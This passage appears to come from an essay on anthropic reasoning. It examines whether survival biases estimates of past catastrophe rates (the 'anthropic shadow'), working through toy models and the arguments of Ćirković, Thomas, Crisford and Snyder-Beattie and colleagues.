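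This result assumes that a narrow range is equally probable on both hypotheses before we take the existence of life into account. If it is equally probable on both given that life exists, learning that the range is narrow leaves the ratio unchanged and Weisberg is right. The first assumption, which favours Fumagalli, seems more natural because it allows life to be less probable by chance when the range is narrow. But it requires us to say how probable various laws of physics were before we considered whether life exists.

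Kotzen claims less for the fine-tuning argument than some who cite him do. He describes his paper as "only a very limited defense" of the argument and allows that some other objection to it could work. He also doubts that the argument and its many-universes version, which he leaves aside, must succeed or fail together. He refers to the philosopher Roger White on the differences between the two. White argued in *Fine-Tuning and Multiple Universes* (2000) that having many universes makes it more probable that some universe permits life, but no more probable that this one does. A designer who set the constants of this universe could have made it more probable that this one permits life.

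## What survival shows about the rate of past catastrophes

Kotzen's rule bears on a dispute about past catastrophes, though he does not discuss them. Geologists estimate how often huge eruptions or asteroid impacts happen by counting those in the Earth's past. None of these can have wiped out all life, or nobody would be here to count them. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that we have therefore "systematically underestimated" how often such catastrophes happen. The title refers to catastrophes that no one could find in their own past, because no one would have survived them.

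Whether they are right depends largely on whether we assume our survival (the conditional rule) or count it as evidence (the joint rule).

### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

The argument rests on a toy model, which Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already set out. In each period there is a chance P of a catastrophe, and a chance Q that our ancestors survive it if it happens. A period can therefore pass quietly (probability 1 − P), bring a catastrophe that they survive (PQ), or end the story. Someone alive at the end of the period can rule out the last possibility, so for them the probability that a catastrophe happened is

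PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković's example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago, or slightly larger. He supposes that P is 0.5 per million years or so and that Q is 0.1. The formula then gives 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high, and Ćirković takes this factor to measure how badly survivors underestimate the risk. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches 0, so he concludes that the past is no guide to events that nobody could survive.

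The arithmetic is correct, but it uses a known rate of 1/2 to calculate how many eruptions survivors should expect to find. Someone estimating a risk has to do the reverse and infer the rate from the record.

### One record under both rules

Suppose Q is 0.1 and geologists find exactly one eruption in eleven periods. The observed frequency is 1/11, and multiplying it by 5.5 would give a rate of 1/2. Let E be the record of one eruption and I the fact that life survived all eleven periods. If the rate is p, then

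P(I | p) = (1 − p + pQ)^11

P(E | p and I) = 11 × r × (1 − r)^10, where r = pQ / (1 − p + pQ)

Here r is the chance of an eruption in a period that life survived, and 11 is the number of periods in which the single eruption could have occurred.

The conditional rule uses only the second formula, which gives the record a probability of 0.386 if the rate p is 1/2 and 0.099 if p is 1/11, so the record favours 1/2 by about 3.9 to 1. No other rate fits the record better, because the formula is highest when r is 1/11, which requires p to be 1/2. Someone who assumes survival should therefore accept the full correction, a factor of 5.5.

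But survival was much more probable at the lower rate. The first formula gives survival a probability of 0.391 if the rate is 1/11 and 0.0014 if it is 1/2, which favours 1/11 by about 281 to 1. The joint rule combines the two factors by dividing 281 by 3.9, which gives about 72 to 1 in favour of 1/11.

Multiplying the formulas shows why the correction disappears. The expression 1 − p + pQ cancels, leaving

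P(E and I | p) = 11 × pQ × (1 − p)^10

Q now multiplies the likelihood of every rate equally, so it cancels out of any likelihood ratio. The remaining factor is the likelihood for a coin that lands heads once in eleven tosses, which is highest when p is 1/11. For k eruptions in n periods, the best fit is k/n, the observed frequency. The deadliness of eruptions makes no difference because, once we know there were k of them, the chance of surviving them all is Q^k whatever the rate.

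Suppose a million planets have an eruption rate of 1/2 per period and another million have a rate of 1/11. After eleven periods, about 540 of the first million and 38,600 of the second should still have life and exactly one eruption in their past. Ćirković is right that observers on those 540 would underestimate their risk if they relied on the record, but almost 99% of the planets with that record have the lower rate.

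A record of eleven periods is still weak evidence. It favours a rate of 1/11 over a rate of 1/5 by only 1.6 to 1, so a geologist with good physical reasons to expect the higher rate should not abandon that estimate.

Real records also have gaps. Suppose life had survived eleven earlier periods, but the rocks from that time are gone. Survival through those periods favours a rate of 1/11 over 1/2 by another factor of 281, bringing the total to about 20,000 to 1, and the best-fitting rate falls to about 1/21. In this case survival does call for correcting the observed frequency downward.

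The result also holds for catastrophes that helped to produce us. Ćirković points out that the asteroid impact of about 65 million years ago had to be roughly the size it was for humans to appear, since a smaller or larger one would have changed the course of evolution. But if we know which impacts happened, the underlying rate doesn't further affect whether humans evolved, so it cancels as before.

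### Catastrophes that nobody could survive

If Q is 0, every eruption is fatal, so survivors are certain to find none in their past. P(E | p and I) is then 1 for every rate below 1, and under the conditional rule a record without eruptions doesn't favor any of these rates over another. The anthropic objection to fine-tuning applies the same reasoning to physical constants.

Under the joint rule, the likelihood of a rate p is the chance of eleven periods without an eruption, (1 − p)^11. This favours a rate of 1/11 over 1/2 by about 718 to 1. The best fit is a rate of 0, which is presumably too low, so in a sense the survivors' count underestimates the danger. However, Thomas (2024) observes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the same is true of a coin that has landed tails a thousand times in a row. The usual remedy is to start with a prior opinion about the rate and revise it. If every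 rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally probable beforehand, eleven periods without an eruption should leave an estimate of 1/13.

### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, does not cite Kotzen but reaches the same result with a similar argument. He too begins with a fishing net whose holes are too big to catch small fish. If the net's owner knows that someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish, just as the coarse net was evidence when Kotzen's research assistant chose it. Thomas thinks survival is like the designed net, because whether people are still on Earth depends on how often fatal eruptions happen.

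His main argument starts with Jacob, who tosses an ordinary coin many times to find out how biased it is. Jacob should become confident that the chance of heads is close to the frequency he observes. A dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads watches the tosses and stays silent throughout. Its silence doesn't change Jacob's estimate, because he already knows how many heads there were, and the coin's bias affects the dog only through that number.

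Thomas then replaces heads with eruptions and barking with extinction. Jill studies the Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. If life on Earth had ended, she would have been there to observe it, so nothing about the Earth is in an anthropic shadow for her. She should estimate the rate of eruptions as Jacob estimates the bias of his coin. Jack lives on Earth and would not exist if there had been a fatal eruption. But he and Jill can share everything else they know, including the full list of eruptions and the fact that they both exist. The only remaining difference is that one of them can say "I am Jack" and the other "I am Jill". Given what they share, the two statements are equally likely to be true whatever the rate of eruptions, so learning which is true should not change anyone's estimate.

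The step from Jacob to Jill is more contentious. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, whereas the dog presumably doesn't, and this difference matters on some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world. Thomas says that in normal situations we should match our confidence to known chances, whatever someone ignorant of their own identity ought to believe. That seems sensible, but he acknowledges that it is likely to be controversial.

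An argument about decisions supports the same conclusion without relying on theories of identity. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, imagines Russian roulette with two guns like those in Weisberg's example, except that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. If surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to keep it for the second. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive about once in a thousand, because they must face the dangerous gun in one of the rounds. In the comments, Jonas Moss first defended the conditional likelihood because one can never observe one's own absence. He gave up the argument after this reply, though he remained uncomfortable with pretending that we could have observed non-existence.

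Will Howard raised a related objection in the online discussion that Rose (2024) opened about Thomas's paper. Everyone who survives a deadly lottery long enough to make a decision has a reassuring record, so Howard expected survivors who trusted their records to take too many risks. Howard then wrote a simulation, found that ordinary Bayesian updating gave the survivors the best strategy, and withdrew the objection.

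### Estimates for human extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies similar reasoning to real data. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural extinction has a constant rate of μ per year, the chance of lasting that long is e^(−200,000μ). This is close to 1 when μ is 10^−8, but only about one in a million when μ is 6.9 × 10^−5. The paper concludes that the annual chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. This figure does not cover dangers that our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war.

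They then test whether a selection effect could have misled them. Perhaps a species needs a long time to develop science, so anyone able to study the question will find a long history behind them. To allow for this, they calculate likelihoods assuming that humans survived long enough to become observers. If a species can become observers by chance at any time, the bound rises to at most 8.3 × 10^−5. When the extinction rate is high, the few species that become observers usually do so early, so they find a short history behind them.

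But if the step takes a fixed 200,000 years, every species of observers finds that it has survived at least that long. The adjusted likelihood is then 1 for every extinction rate, so survival no longer bounds the rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend the bound by arguing that a fixed time is implausible, since some human groups showed modern behaviour more than 100,000 years before others.

Thomas argues that the bound doesn't need this defence. Let T be how long the species lasts, S how long it takes to become observers, and t the 200,000 years so far. The adjusted likelihood assumes that T is at least S, which is itself evidence about the extinction rate. It also omits part of what we know, which is that humans have already become observers and are still here. The probability of all this is

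P(T ≥ t ≥ S | μ) = P(S ≤ t) × e^(−μt)

provided that the extinction rate doesn't affect how long it takes to become observers. The first factor is then the same for every μ, so the adjustment cancels and the original bound returns, even with a fixed time. Thomas is correcting the method here more than the answer, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also concluded that their bound was sound. They also checked it against evidence that does not depend on human survival. Estimates from fossils put the typical extinction rate for mammals no higher than 1.8 × 10^−6 a year, nearly 40 times below the bound.

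Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, do not use survival as evidence, because they think it gives "a false sense of security". They consider events such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They infer, with 95% confidence, that the typical time before such an event is more than 2.5 billion years. Thomas counts survival since the Big Bang as evidence and gets a lower bound of 4.5 billion years at the same confidence level. Once survival is counted, the Earth's late formation provides no further evidence in Tegmark and Bostrom's model.

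### A universe with many inhabited planets

So far, I has stood for the survival of life on one particular planet. The case for the shadow is stronger if I says only that observers exist somewhere, and the universe is large. Suppose a million planets share the same unknown rate of eruptions, again with Q at 0.1. After eleven periods, about 1,400 still have inhabitants if the rate is 1/2, and about 391,000 if it is 1/11. Observers are practically certain to exist somewhere at either rate, so the factor of 281 in favour of the lower rate disappears. If we then treat the Earth as a random pick from the inhabited planets, its single eruption favours 1/2 by 3.9 to 1, so the shadow applies again.

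This would be the right way to reason if someone had searched the million planets until they found an inhabited one, like the organiser who kept looking for survivors of firing squads. A Martian who chose to study the Earth before knowing its fate is more like an organiser who picked the prisoners before their executions. Our own case is harder to classify, since nobody searched for us or picked us in advance.

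Two proposals about how to reason in such cases are well known. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, meaning a group you count yourself in. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number.

The table applies these to the million planets, assuming every inhabited planet has the same population and ignoring everything after the eleventh period. Ratios above 1 favour a rate of 1/11 over 1/2.

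| Approach | What survival shows | What the record adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planet, joint rule | 281 | 1/3.9 | 72 |
| Self-sampling among people alive after period 11 | 1 | 1/3.9 | 1/3.9 |
| Self-sampling among people alive after any of the 11 periods | 50 | 1/3.9 | 13 |
| Self-indication | 281 | 1/3.9 | 72 |

About 5.7% of all these people live after the eleventh period if the rate is 1/11, but only about 0.11% do if it is 1/2, which gives the figure of 50. Finding yourself that late is therefore still evidence for the lower rate, but it is weaker than under self-indication because a low rate also adds people in earlier periods. Crisford identifies this weakening with the doomsday argument, according to which humanity will probably die out fairly soon because we would otherwise be living unusually early in its history.

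So the full shadow needs a narrow reference class, with only observers at the same stage of history as us. Crisford finds this class arbitrary and hard to define outside toy models. "The same stage" could mean 4.5 billion years into a planet's existence or 100,000 years into the use of language. Crisford also notes that Bostrom, a proponent of the shadow, has said that anthropic conclusions should not depend heavily on the choice of reference class.

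With broader reference classes, self-sampling and self-indication can give similar results. In Rose's thread, Lukas Finnveden considers two planets that share an annual extinction risk of either 1/2 or 1/10. The two risks are equally likely at the start, and each planet's history lasts at most two years. After a planet survives one year, its inhabitants should give the higher risk a probability of about 38.5% under self-sampling and 35.7% under self-indication.

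The joint rule does not determine which of the two assumptions to use. It requires a value for P(I | H), which in a universe with many observers depends on how probable it is that you, rather than someone else, would be among them. Kotzen has no objection to Radford Neal's principle of using all of one's memories as evidence. This gives nearly the same answer as self-indication, because more observers make it more probable that someone with exactly those memories exists, unless the universe is so large that such a person is almost certain to exist anyway. The question remains open, however, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) adapts Neal's principle by also counting the reasoner's selection from a pool of potential observers, with a result closely related to self-sampling.

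There is also no agreement that we can take the existence of observers for granted. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that nobody should expect to observe a lifeless world, but denies that this explains why life exists.

Thomas's paper seems to have received no full published reply in 2025 or 2026. In Rose's thread, the blogger Scott Alexander came to distinguish two claims, which he thought the paper had helped to separate. The stronger claim is that the anthropic shadow follows without unusual assumptions. The weaker claim is that it might hold given many planets and an odd reference class, and he thought this might be no stranger than other anthropic paradoxes. The idea is still used in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025), which applies it to international politics. One commenter there compared it to believing in magic under a new name.
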